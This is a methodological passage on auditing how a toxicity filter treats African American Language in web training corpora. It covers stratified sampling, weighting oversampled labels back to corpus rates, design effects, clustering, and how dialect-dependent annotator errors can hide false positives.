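The filter's score can help, because its errors often fall near its threshold. Kumar and Raj tested this on three classifiers, two of them for text. They divided each test set into up to ten strata by the classifier's confidence and measured how many labels they needed to estimate accuracy to within one percentage point on average. The table shows the saving in labels compared with random sampling, for selected ways of forming the strata. For Neyman allocation, they estimated the strata's standard deviations from a small first round of labels.

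| Test set | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (rcv1) | 23% | 58.5% | 59% |
| Newsgroup posts (news20) | 16% | 22% | 27% |
| Machine-learning challenge data (epsilon) | 12.5% | 16% | 23% |

Equal allocation was risky. On the epsilon data, it was less precise than random sampling for six of the seven ways of forming strata. The savings also varied a good deal between test sets. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found similar variation in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, which measured an image classifier's accuracy on many tasks using ten strata of predicted accuracy. The gain in efficiency ranged from nothing to about tenfold. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random sampling because it relied on the classifier's own confidence to estimate each stratum's standard deviation.

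Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show how allocating labels by an automatic judge's uncertainty can go wrong. For each of 19 question-answering systems, they used 250 human labels to estimate the share of 1,000 answers that the cited evidence supported. The judge had scored every answer, and they grouped the answers into ten strata by score. Compared with proportional allocation, allocating by uncertainty reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it for others, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the rule cut the top stratum's labels from 25 to five because the judge was almost certain about those answers, although people found that only 77% of them were supported.

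A dialect audit is especially vulnerable to this failure. A toxicity filter may give very high scores to harmless AAL texts that contain certain words. If the auditor used the filter's confidence to allocate labels, the documents with the most serious errors would receive the fewest. A safer approach is to use scores to form the strata, give each one labels in proportion to its size, and add labels near the threshold without taking them from the extremes. Liu and Fogliato both recommend proportional allocation across score strata as the default, although they tested it on overall rates. In a dialect audit, the auditor should apply it within each dialect stratum, after deciding how far to oversample that stratum.

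Scores can also guide selection within a stratum. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) allocated labels to strata in proportion to their size, then favoured the items in each stratum that were most likely to be errors. On a digit-recognition task with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 900 random ones. Stratifying also helped when scores were poor. On a small medical data set, favouring likely errors was slightly worse than random sampling without strata, but 1.65 times as efficient with them. On another digit task, however, score-based selection worked better without strata.

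Crossing dialect, decision and score multiplies the number of strata, and the auditor needs at least two labels in each to estimate its variance. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, ten score bins in each of four task groups spread 100 labels over 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each. Five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate. A dialect audit with a few thousand labels can probably use at most three dialect strata, two decisions and two or three score bands.

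## How are oversampled results turned back into rates for the whole corpus?

The auditor weights each labelled document by the number of corpus documents it represents. Without these weights, oversampled strata count for too much, and the results describe the sample instead of the corpus.

### Weights and totals

If the auditor draws *n*ₕ of the *N*ₕ documents in a stratum at random, each document there has an inclusion probability *π* of *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ and a weight of *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ. To estimate how many documents in the corpus have some property, the auditor adds up the weights of the sampled documents that have it:

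estimated total = sum of *yᵢ*/*πᵢ* over the sampled documents,

where *yᵢ* is 1 if document *i* has the property and 0 if it does not. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. As *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) explains, it is unbiased under any design that gives every member of the population some chance of selection.

The proof is short. Let *dᵢ* be 1 if document *i* enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then the sum of *dᵢyᵢ*/*πᵢ* over the whole corpus. Across all the samples that the design could produce, *dᵢ* averages *πᵢ*, so the two cancel and the average estimate is the sum of *yᵢ*, the true total. (If *πᵢ* is zero, they cannot cancel, which is why weights cannot repair a sample drawn only by keyword.)

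The proof does not depend on the screener's accuracy, so a weak screener does not bias the audit. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) relies on the same property when it proposes stratified audits of online platforms under that European Union law.

### Estimating the false positive rate

A false positive rate is a ratio of two totals, and the auditor knows neither of them. The auditor therefore estimates both from the same sample and divides:

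estimated rate = (total weight of wrongly removed AAL texts) / (total weight of acceptable AAL texts).

Statisticians call this a Hájek estimate. *Modelling Complex Survey Data Using R, SAS, SPSS and Stata* (2020) defines it as a Horvitz–Thompson total divided by the estimated size of the population, which here consists of the acceptable AAL documents.

For example, in the two-phase design described earlier, people read 2,000 flagged and 20,000 unflagged documents from a corpus of 400 million. The table shows a typical result.

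| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each document | 160 | 20,000 | |
| Acceptable AAL texts found | 560 | 3 | 563 |
| Of which wrongly removed | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Estimated acceptable AAL documents in the corpus | 89,600 | 60,000 | 149,600 |
| Estimated wrongly removed documents in the corpus | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

The weighted false positive rate is 12,000/149,600, or 8.0%. The unweighted rate is 75/563, or 13.3%, almost the same as the rate for flagged AAL alone. The true rate in this example is 9.9%.

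Dividing by an estimated denominator often helps even when the true denominator is known. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, imagines a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The owner would like to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size. The circus statistician insists on random selection, and so gives Sambo a selection probability of 99/100 and each of the others 1/4,900. If Sambo is selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If another elephant is selected, the estimate is 4,900 times that elephant's weight. These estimates average out to the right total, but none is close to it. The Hájek method divides by the sum of the sampling weights, which gives the chosen elephant's own weight as the average. Multiplying by 50 then gives a sensible total.

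The ratio has a small bias of its own, which shrinks as the sample grows but can be serious when a stratum yields few relevant texts. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) studies recall in document searches, the share of relevant documents that a search retrieves. If a sample of the unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, the estimated recall is 100%. Likewise, if a dialect auditor finds no unacceptable AAL texts among the documents the filter kept, the estimated false negative rate is zero. If the auditor finds no acceptable AAL texts among the unflagged documents, which would happen in about 6% of audits like the one above, the estimated false positive rate is the rate for flagged AAL.

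The standard error must also allow for the uncertain denominator. With *R* as the estimated rate and *wᵢ* as the weights, it is approximately

√(sum of *wᵢ*²(*yᵢ* − *R*)²) / (sum of *wᵢ*),

where both sums run over the acceptable AAL texts in the sample. In the example, this gives 2.1 percentage points. Yet if the auditor repeated the whole audit many times, the estimates would typically differ from the true rate by about 5 points. The formula gives too small a value here because none of the three unflagged texts was wrongly removed, so the sample shows no variation among them. The normal interval has the same weakness when an auditor observes no errors.

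### When the auditor can skip the weights

Weights cancel out of a ratio when they are all equal. The false positive rate on flagged AAL is 75/560 with or without weights, because every flagged document has a weight of 160. An auditor who reports a rate for a single evenly sampled stratum can therefore use the raw counts.

A rate can be calculated without weights only if every document in its denominator had the same chance of being sampled. Suppose the auditor labels 500 removed and 500 kept documents from the flagged stratum. The false positive rate needs weights because its denominator, all acceptable texts, includes documents from both groups, which are usually sampled at different rates. The share of removals that are wrong can be calculated directly from the 500 removed documents, since they all have the same weight.

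Weighted and unweighted rates would also agree, on average, if the filter made errors equally often in every stratum. But an auditor can't assume this, because the audit is partly meant to measure whether error rates differ between strata.

### What uneven weights cost

Human judgements collected by Deas and colleagues show how weighting affects both an estimate and its precision. The researchers oversampled C4 documents with high AAL scores because earlier studies had relied on such documents. Each weight in the table is the number of documents in a band divided by the number judged in that band, assuming that the 1,054 judged texts followed the planned shares exactly.

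| AAL score | Documents in C4 | Share of documents | Share of sample | Weight | With AAL features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 69.6% | 10% | 398 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 21.4% | 15% | 82 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 7.2% | 30% | 14 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 1.5% | 35% | 2.5 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 0.2% | 10% | 1.1 | 23.0% |

Averaging the last column using each band's share of the sample gives the unweighted result, that 34% of the texts have AAL features. Using each band's share of the documents instead gives the weighted result, 42%. The weighted figure is higher because the lowest band, where AAL features were most common, contains 70% of the documents but supplied only 10% of the sample.

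The design effect measures the loss of precision. Let *W*ₕ be a band's share of the documents, *s*ₕ its share of the sample and *n* the total number of texts, so that the band has *s*ₕ*n* of them. If the outcome has the same variance, *S*², in every band, the weighted average has a variance equal to the sum of *W*ₕ²*S*²/(*s*ₕ*n*). A simple random sample of *n* texts would have a variance of *S*²/*n*. Dividing the first by the second leaves

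design effect = sum of *W*ₕ²/*s*ₕ = 4.85 + 0.31 + 0.02 + 0.00 + 0.00 ≈ 5.2.

The same number comes from a formula that Leslie Kish, the statistician who introduced the term "design effect", gave for unequal weights:

design effect = *n* × (sum of *wᵢ*²) / (sum of *wᵢ*)².

The effective sample size is 1,054/5.2, or about 200. Nearly all the variance comes from the lowest band, where 105 texts represent 70% of the documents. The weighted estimate of 42% has a 95% interval of about 35% to 49%. An analyst who ignored the sampling design would report 34%, with an interval of 31% to 37% that excludes the weighted estimate.

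This calculation treats the variances as equal across score bands. They are not quite equal, but using each band's own variance still gives a design effect of 5.2. The calculation also ignores the C4 blocklist, which matters more. The blocklist had removed a quarter of the judged texts, and the weights used by Deas and colleagues account for score bands but not for this split. Only the other three quarters count toward a rate for C4 as released, which lowers the effective sample size to about 150. The 42% is also probably a little high for released C4, because the annotators found AAL more often among the removed texts.

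The weights cannot extend the result to the roughly 220,000 flagged C4 documents with scores below 0.5, because the annotators had no chance of seeing them. Without assumptions about those documents, the share of all flagged documents with AAL features could be anywhere from 9% to 88%.

Follow-up questions have even smaller effective samples. Deas and colleagues limited one question, whether a text was appropriate for a language model to generate, to texts in which annotators had found AAL features. If the split between kept and removed texts was the same in every band, about 270 texts from released C4 qualified, and weighting reduces their effective sample size to about 60. The estimate that 28.9% of AAL texts were judged inappropriate therefore has an interval of roughly 19% to 41%, before allowing for disagreement among annotators.

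Deas and colleagues chose a design that is reasonable for purposes other than estimating rates for the whole corpus. It gave them about 470 texts with scores of 0.8 or more, whereas a proportional sample would have given about 18, but it produces a worse estimate of the overall average.

### An oversampled audit without weights

The finding that annotators would keep 88.5% of filter-flagged content also comes from an oversampled set. Stranisci and colleagues grouped candidate sentences by how four filters and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) had classified them, then took more from the groups where these systems disagreed. They do not describe weighting the result, and their appendix contains only tables of flag rates.

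Without weights, the 88.5% describes only the filter-flagged sentences among the 500 that the annotators read, not filter-flagged sentences across Common Crawl.

In an invented example, guardrails also flag 60% of all filter-flagged sentences, and annotators would keep 80% of those flagged by both and 95% of the rest, or 86% overall. If only 20% of the labelled sentences were flagged by both, the unweighted figure is 92%. In the actual study, the bias could go in either direction. The annotators there would also have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged content, so agreement between a filter and a guardrail may not make a removal much more likely to be right.

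An analyst could probably still weight the study's results, because the systems classified every sentence in the full data. The weight for each pattern of agreement would be the number of sentences with that pattern divided by the number of those that were labelled. The analyst would first have to resolve a discrepancy in the counts. The 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869, but the combined set has 308,308.

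If the selection method is unknown, an analyst can try to estimate the weights by comparing the labelled items with the full collection. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested this on a classifier that identifies where a recording was made, such as on a bus or in a park. They had correct labels for all 1,620 recordings, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. They selected subsets in five ways and estimated weights with three methods, all of which compare how common each kind of recording is in the subset and in the full collection.

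The weights helped when the subset had been chosen for variety, although one method overshot the true accuracy for some subsets. No method worked when the subset contained only the recordings the classifier was least certain about, probably because no labelled recording resembled the easy ones. A dialect auditor who labelled only documents near the filter's threshold would have the same problem. Recording every inclusion probability when drawing the sample takes almost no effort and avoids this.

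### One text with a very large weight

In the two-phase example, an unflagged document has 125 times the weight of a flagged one. If the filter had wrongly removed one of the three unflagged AAL texts, the estimated total of wrong removals would rise from 12,000 to 32,000, and the false positive rate from 8.0% to 21.4%. This would happen in about 12% of such audits. Kish's formula gives the 563 acceptable AAL texts an effective sample size of only 18. Using 18 in the Wilson formula gives an interval from about 2% to 29% around the 8.0%, which reflects the uncertainty much better than the standard error of 2.1 points.

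In a well-known case, a tracking poll for the 2016 U.S. presidential election by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times gave a very large weight to a 19-year-old Black man who supported Donald Trump. His weight was up to 30 times the average and up to 300 times the smallest, according to a New York Times article quoted in Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* (2016). He could shift the national margin by one point and was enough on his own to put Trump's support among Black voters into double digits.

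In *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016), the Los Angeles Times argued that its poll's large weights ensured fair representation of small groups, that the 19-year-old's effect on the national result was often less than a point, and that the margin of error grew whenever the results shifted suddenly. It conceded that such weights can skew results, especially for the subgroup. That skew matters most for a dialect audit, where the subgroup's rate is the main result.

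The usual remedy is trimming, or capping the weights at a maximum. The table shows the effect of a cap of 1,600, ten times the weight of a flagged document.

| Estimated false positive rate | No unflagged AAL text wrongly removed | One wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Weights capped at 1,600 | 12.7% | 14.4% |
| No weights | 13.3% | 13.5% |

Trimming the weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it. Over many audits, the capped estimate would average 12.9%, 3 points above the true rate, because the cap reduces the influence of the unflagged texts, which the filter removes less often. Its standard error would be about 1.5 points, compared with about 5 for the full weights, so its typical total error is smaller, at about 3.4 points. But a 95% interval around the capped estimate would miss the true rate about half the time, because the interval accounts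 for variance but not bias.

An auditor who trims the weights should choose the cap before seeing the labels and also publish the untrimmed estimate. It is often clearer to report a precise rate for flagged AAL and the community-wide rate with its wide interval.

### Adjusting the weights to known totals

A random sample rarely matches the corpus exactly. If the auditor knows the size of some groups in the corpus, post-stratification can correct the mismatch after sampling. The auditor weights each sampled document by the number of corpus documents in its group divided by the number of sampled documents in that group, so that the weights in each group add up to its known size.

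The filter's decision is a convenient grouping because it is recorded for every document. In the example corpus, the filter removed 59,480 of the 320,000 documents in the flagged stratum. A sample of 2,000 should include about 372 removed documents, but suppose it includes 390.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 59,480 | 260,520 |
| Documents in the sample | 390 | 1,610 |
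| Adjusted weight | 152.5 | 161.8 |
| Acceptable AAL texts in the sample | 78 | 480 |

With equal weights, the false positive rate would be 78/558, or 14.0%. The adjusted weights give 13.3%, which matches the true rate for flagged AAL. The adjustment would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 21%, as much as labelling 27% more documents would.

The auditor cannot post-stratify by dialect itself, because nobody knows how many AAL documents the corpus contains. The proportion of African Americans in the population is no substitute, because it is a proportion of people, not web pages.

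Group membership must also be measured the same way in the sample and in the known totals. The 2016 poll matched its sample to the 2012 election result using what respondents said about how they had voted. As the Los Angeles Times acknowledged, people tend to claim that they voted for the winner, so the weighted sample may have contained too few actual Obama voters. Dropping this adjustment generally changed the result by one or two points, and it changed which candidate led in three of the poll's 14 weeks. An auditor faces the same risk when annotators assign topics to the sampled documents but a classifier assigns them to the corpus.

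### Counting documents or tokens

So far, each document has counted once, whatever its length. But language models train on tokens, so an auditor may also want to know what share of the tokens in a community's acceptable text the filter removes. To estimate this, the auditor multiplies each document's weight by its token count in both the numerator and the denominator.

Rates per document and per token can differ widely because document lengths vary between sources and filter errors can depend on length. The AAL web documents that Deas and colleagues took from RedPajama-v2 were on average about 26 times as long as their AAL tweets. If one token in 10,000 is a blocklisted word, and such words occur independently, a blocklist removes 0.5% of documents with 50 tokens and 9.5% of those with 1,000.

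Suppose an evenly weighted sample contains 100 acceptable AAL documents of two lengths.

| | Documents | Wrongly removed | Tokens | Tokens wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts of 50 tokens | 80 | 4 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Pages of 1,000 tokens | 20 | 6 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 24,000 | 6,200 |

The false positive rate is 10% by document and 26% by token. The document rate measures how often the filter wrongly excludes a document, and the token rate measures how much training text the community loses. Either can be the main measure, but the auditor should choose it in advance. The token rate is usually less precise because a few long documents dominate it. The 100 documents here have an effective sample size of about 29 for the token rate, by Kish's formula.

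### Documents from the same website

Pages from one website often share an author, a subject and a template, so a filter tends to treat them alike. Twenty lyrics pages from one site therefore provide less information about the filter than 20 pages from different sites. If the auditor samples websites first and then documents within them, and each site contributes *k* texts, the design effect is

1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*.

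The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how much more alike outcomes are within a site than between sites. It is 0 if knowing the site does not help predict the outcome, and 1 if all texts from a site have the same outcome. The table gives effective sample sizes for 560 acceptable AAL texts.

| Texts per site | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 487 | 295 |
| 20 | 287 | 84 |

When weights are also uneven, the total design effect is roughly the product of the design effects from weighting and clustering. If the 1,054 texts that Deas and colleagues collected had come from a sample of websites, with three texts from each and a *ρ* of 0.2, clustering would have cut the effective sample size by a further factor of 1.4, from about 200 to about 145.

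If the auditor selects documents individually at random, the usual formulas are valid for that corpus without a correction for clustering, even if many of the documents come from one site. The auditor does need to account for clustering when generalising beyond the corpus, for instance to how the filter would treat next year's crawl, which will include other websites.

For their four largest corpora, Deas and colleagues used data files as clusters, analysing randomly chosen files instead of randomly chosen documents. In RedPajama-v2, the files contained 176 million documents, and the reported AAL share was 0.18%, with a 99% interval of plus or minus 0.09 points. A simple random sample of that many documents would have an interval of about plus or minus 0.0008 points. The reported interval is more than 100 times as wide, which suggests that AAL is spread very unevenly across the files. A simple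 random sample of about 15,000 documents would give an interval that wide. Unequal file sizes may explain why the paper's raw counts give 0.39% instead of 0.18%, because an average of the files' shares that ignores their sizes can differ a great deal from the share of all documents.

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty without requiring a value for *ρ*. The auditor randomly draws as many websites as the sample contains, with replacement. Each time a site is drawn, the auditor includes all its sampled documents with their weights, then recalculates the false positive rate from the full set of draws. After repeating this process at least 1,000 times, the auditor takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the design sampled sites within strata, the bootstrap must resample them within strata too. The method works poorly with only a handful of sites, and if the sample has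 no wrong removals in a stratum, the resamples will have none there either.

Stranisci and colleagues used this method, with documents as clusters of sentences, to calculate intervals for how well their filters and guardrails agreed. But for the flag rates of different groups, they used Wilson intervals, which treat sentences as independent. This could matter for some of the most striking results, such as the sexual-vocabulary blocklist flagging 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America. A rate that close to 100% might come from a few sites that repeat similar text, in which case the Wilson interval would be much too narrow.

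An auditor can also limit clustering in advance by capping the number of documents labelled per site. The cap changes the inclusion probabilities, so the weights must change too. If the initial sample contains 20 documents from one site and the auditor labels two of them at random, each of those two must get ten times its original weight.

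## What if the human labels also err by dialect?

Sampling theory assumes that the gold labels are correct. Random selection and weighting make a sample represent the corpus, but they cannot correct wrong labels. If annotators call harmless AAL texts toxic, a larger sample will contain more of these mistakes, and the confidence interval will narrow around the wrong rate.

### Evidence that labels depend on dialect

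Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether annotators judge a tweet differently when they know its likely dialect. They asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw its dialect, as estimated by Blodgett and colleagues' model, and a third was instructed to consider the author's likely race. Five workers from each set labelled every tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAL tweets.

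| What workers knew | Offensive to them | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Its likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Its author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", all the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on the first question. On the second question, knowing the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers by 9 points, more than the 5-point gap in error rates that the earlier sample sizes were calculated to detect.

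The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Primed workers could therefore have labeled some offensive tweets as inoffensive.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people rate 15 posts, five of them in AAL, and 173 people rate 571 posts. In the 571-post set, conservative annotators rated AAL posts as more offensive and more racist. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs also rated the five AAL posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, compared with −0.57 for anti-Black posts. Black and White annotators did not differ in how offensive they found AAL posts, so an auditor who recruits annotators by race alone may gain little.

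Fluency in the dialect may matter more. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) compared emotion labels from three African American annotators who spoke AAL with labels from nine annotators who did not, on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The non-speakers saw more disgust in tweets with many AAL features, and their labels correlated more strongly with profanity.

### How shared errors hide false positives

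Suppose an evenly weighted sample contains 1,000 AAL texts, 700 of them acceptable. The filter wrongly removes 70 of the 700 (10%) and wrongly keeps 60 of the other 300 (20%). The annotators recognise every text that should be removed, but they also call 70 acceptable texts toxic. The effect on the audit depends on which 70 texts they mislabel.

If the annotators err independently of the filter, they mislabel a tenth of the acceptable texts it removed and a tenth of those it kept. If the same words trigger errors in both, more of the errors fall on the same texts. In the last column, the annotators mislabel 42 of the 70 acceptable texts that the filter removed and only 28 of the 630 it kept.

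| | Correct labels | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled acceptable | 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Of which removed | 70 | 63 | 28 |
| Measured false positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Labelled as deserving removal | 300 | 370 | 370 |
| Of which kept | 60 | 123 | 88 |
| Measured false negative rate | 20% | 33% | 24% |

With shared errors, the audit counts 42 of the filter's mistakes as correct decisions. If the filter's false positive rate on other text is 5% and the labels there are accurate, the filter appears slightly more lenient on AAL, although it errs twice as often there. Labelling 100,000 AAL texts would give the same 4.4%, with a standard error of under 0.1 points.

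Independent errors are less dangerous here, but they can still bias the false positive rate. Suppose the annotators also call 30 of the 300 unacceptable texts acceptable. The filter correctly removed about 24 of those 30, but they now count as false positives, so the measured rate rises to 87/660, or 13.2%.

Shared errors are likely, because many toxicity filters learn from labels by similar annotators. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on one set of crowdsourced labels. Among tweets that crowdworkers had labelled inoffensive, it called 46.3% of the AAL tweets offensive, against 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. The 46.3% leaves out any harmless AAL tweets that both the workers and the classifier misjudged. Dorn's team found that the better emotion classifiers mostly agreed more with non-speakers than with AAL speakers. Language-model labellers may share the bias, since 18 of the 19 models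 in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* rated AAL texts as more toxic.

### Choosing annotators and what to show them

*Annotators with Attitudes* recommends including AAL speakers as annotators, or people who know that the dialect's markers are not toxic in themselves. The annotation form in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has questions about whether annotators speak AAL, which region's variety they know best and how familiar they are with it in writing. These questions are useful for a web audit because a speaker from one region may misread another region's slang.

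Telling annotators the dialect is riskier on web pages than in the Twitter experiment, because the screener is often wrong. In the example corpus, 60% of the documents it flags are not in AAL. Letting annotators judge the dialect themselves before they judge acceptability, without seeing the screener's flag or the filter's decision, is safer.

Context can change labels in either direction. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected toxicity ratings of machine-generated posts about eight groups, such as Muslims and women. Three members of the group and three non-members rated each post, first alone and then between two invented comments. Adding the comments reduced disagreement between members and non-members on posts about Black and Asian people but increased it for the other six groups. It also changed the labels of some posts about Black people from harmless to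 toxic. An auditor should therefore show annotators the real surrounding page if the filter is meant to judge whole documents.

### One label per text or several?

A majority vote reduces random mistakes. If each annotator independently mislabels a text 10% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. But each extra label uses money that could pay for labeling another text.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that with a large budget, one label per text is best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found, in simulated studies, that rankings were more stable with one rating on each of *n* documents than with two on each of *n*/2.

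Two of the exceptions Dorner and Hardt list apply to a dialect audit. First, label errors may systematically favour the worse classifier, for example if annotators penalise AAL and one of the filters does too. Second, new texts may be expensive. Finding one AAL text in the unflagged stratum of the example corpus means reading about 5,000 documents, which costs $3,750 at the wage and reading speed assumed earlier, while four more opinions on that text cost $3.

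Auditors also need extra labels there to confirm the dialect. If annotators mistake 0.1% of other documents for AAL, reading 20,000 unflagged documents will produce about 20 false AAL texts alongside four real ones, and each will carry the same large weight. A sensible plan is to label every document once and every apparent AAL text several times.

Collecting more labels per text does not correct a misreading that most annotators share. In the shared-error example, suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of calling each of the 70 wrongly removed texts toxic, and a 4.4% chance of calling each of the other acceptable texts toxic. The true false positive rate is 10%, but the measured rate would be 4.4% with one label per text, 3.8% with the majority of three labels, and 3.4% with the majority of five.

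The number of different annotators also matters. Suppose the rate at which annotators mislabel acceptable AAL texts has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average rate for three annotators will typically be 2.9 points from the average for all such annotators, however many texts they read. With 20 annotators, the typical gap falls to 1.1 points. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item on a toxicity data set rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

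Collecting many labels per text is worthwhile if the auditor wants to measure disagreement itself, such as the share of AAL speakers who would keep each text. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that the cheapest reliable design for measuring disagreement almost always had more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that extra raters helped most when measuring average distance from human responses, while extra items helped most when counting how often one model beat another.

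### Correcting for label error

The auditor can correct the rates if the annotators' accuracy is known. Let sensitivity (Se) be the share of texts deserving removal that annotators label correctly, and specificity (Sp) the share of acceptable texts that they label correctly. If a share *T* of texts is truly acceptable, the share labelled acceptable is

*A* = *T* × Sp + (1 − *T*) × (1 − Se), so *T* = (*A* − (1 − Se)) / (Se + Sp − 1).

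The auditor applies this correction separately to removed and kept texts. In the case with independent errors of both kinds, Se and Sp are both 90%. The filter removed 310 texts, and annotators labelled 87 of them (28.1%) acceptable. The corrected share is (0.281 − 0.1)/0.8, or 22.6%, which is 70 texts. The same calculation gives 630 acceptable texts among those kept, so the false positive rate returns to 10% (70 of 700).

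The correction increases the variance of each estimated share, because dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also magnifies random error:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 95% each | 1.2 |
| 90% each | 1.6 |
| 80% each | 2.8 |
| 70% each | 6.3 |

These multipliers assume that the auditor knows both values exactly. Estimating them adds further variance.

When human labelers and the classifier make the same errors, the labelers' overall specificity can't correct the estimated false positive rate. In the example, their specificity is 90% overall, but 40% among removed texts and 96% among kept ones. Correcting with 90% throughout leaves the estimate at 4.4%, while using the separate values recovers the true rate of 10%.

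To estimate these values, the auditor needs a second, better label for a random subsample. Another annotator of the same kind is not enough, because comparing the two sets of labels doesn't reveal the errors they share. Two annotators who each mislabel 10% of texts disagree on 18% of them if their errors are independent, but on none if they mislabel the same texts. A panel of AAL speakers who read the whole page and discuss it is a more credible standard.

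The auditor can use the first labels to choose which texts the panel reads, just as a screener guides the original sample. In the shared-error example, annotators agreed with the filter that 282 removed texts were toxic. These include the 42 hidden false positives. If the panel reads a random 100 of the 282, it should find about 15 acceptable texts. Each represents 2.82 texts, which gives an estimate of about 42. The panel also reads all 88 kept texts that annotators called toxic and finds 28 acceptable. The estimated false positive rate is (28 + 42)/(630 + 42 + 28), or 10%. Its standard error is about 1.5 points; it would be 1.1 if all the first labels had been right. A real audit would also need second labels for some texts first labelled acceptable, and for the comparison texts.

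Auditors can also use the panel's labels to measure how accurate individual annotators are, and compare the filter's errors with theirs. Sabadin and colleagues compared their systems with single native-speaking annotators at separating harmful from harmless messages, and the systems were less accurate in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language.

### When annotators apply different standards

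Correcting labels assumes that each text has one right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations. Two annotators may both fully understand a text and still disagree about whether a language model should learn from it.

The three AAL speakers who judged C4 texts for Deas and colleagues illustrate the difference. Their agreement is expressed as Cohen's kappa:

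kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the four-point ratings reduced to two categories, the average kappa was 0.747 for whether a text had AAL features, 0.188 for whether it was appropriate for a language model to generate, and −0.021 for whether it reinforced stereotypes. Deas and colleagues deliberately defined the last two terms loosely because they wanted personal views. These figures are imprecise. All three annotators shared only 50 texts, and the last two kappas rest on about 14 texts per pair, so the margin of error for one pair's kappa is at least 0.5. Still, they suggest that AAL speakers can reliably identify the community's texts while disagreeing about which ones are acceptable.

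More precise questions can separate labelers' misreadings from differences in their standards. The form in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* distinguishes tweets with no potentially toxic wording, tweets with such wording but a harmless meaning, and tweets with a hostile meaning. AAL speakers are clearly better placed to judge the meaning. Whether a filter should remove harmless profanity is a policy choice, and the auditor can calculate error rates under either policy from the same answers.

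Where standards still differ between groups, the auditor can report the filter's error rates against each group's labels. In the shared-error example, if the first annotators were non-speakers and the panel consisted of AAL speakers, the false positive rate on AAL would be 4.4% by the non-speakers' standard and 10% by the speakers'. Publishing both rates shows that the finding of a disparity depends on which group's labels are used. Suvarna and colleagues go further and treat the targeted group's labels as the gold standard. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts in their study, and non-members more often called a post toxic, although the reverse held for posts about Asian people. Not all of that disagreement reflects different group standards. If six raters shared one standard but each applied it correctly only 80% of the time, the majorities of two panels of three would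 disagree on 19% of posts.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, offer a statistical way to separate the two. Their model assumes each group has one true label for each text, and estimates how often each annotator departs from it. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, majority voting missed more of the minority's labels as the groups diverged, while the model recovered most of them. However, the simulated annotators followed the model's assumption that everyone in a group shares one opinion, which the AAL speakers' low agreement on stereotypes calls into question. If five annotators per text were drawn at random from this mix, about a third of texts would have no label from the minority. An auditor can avoid this by assigning a fixed number of annotators from each group to every text.

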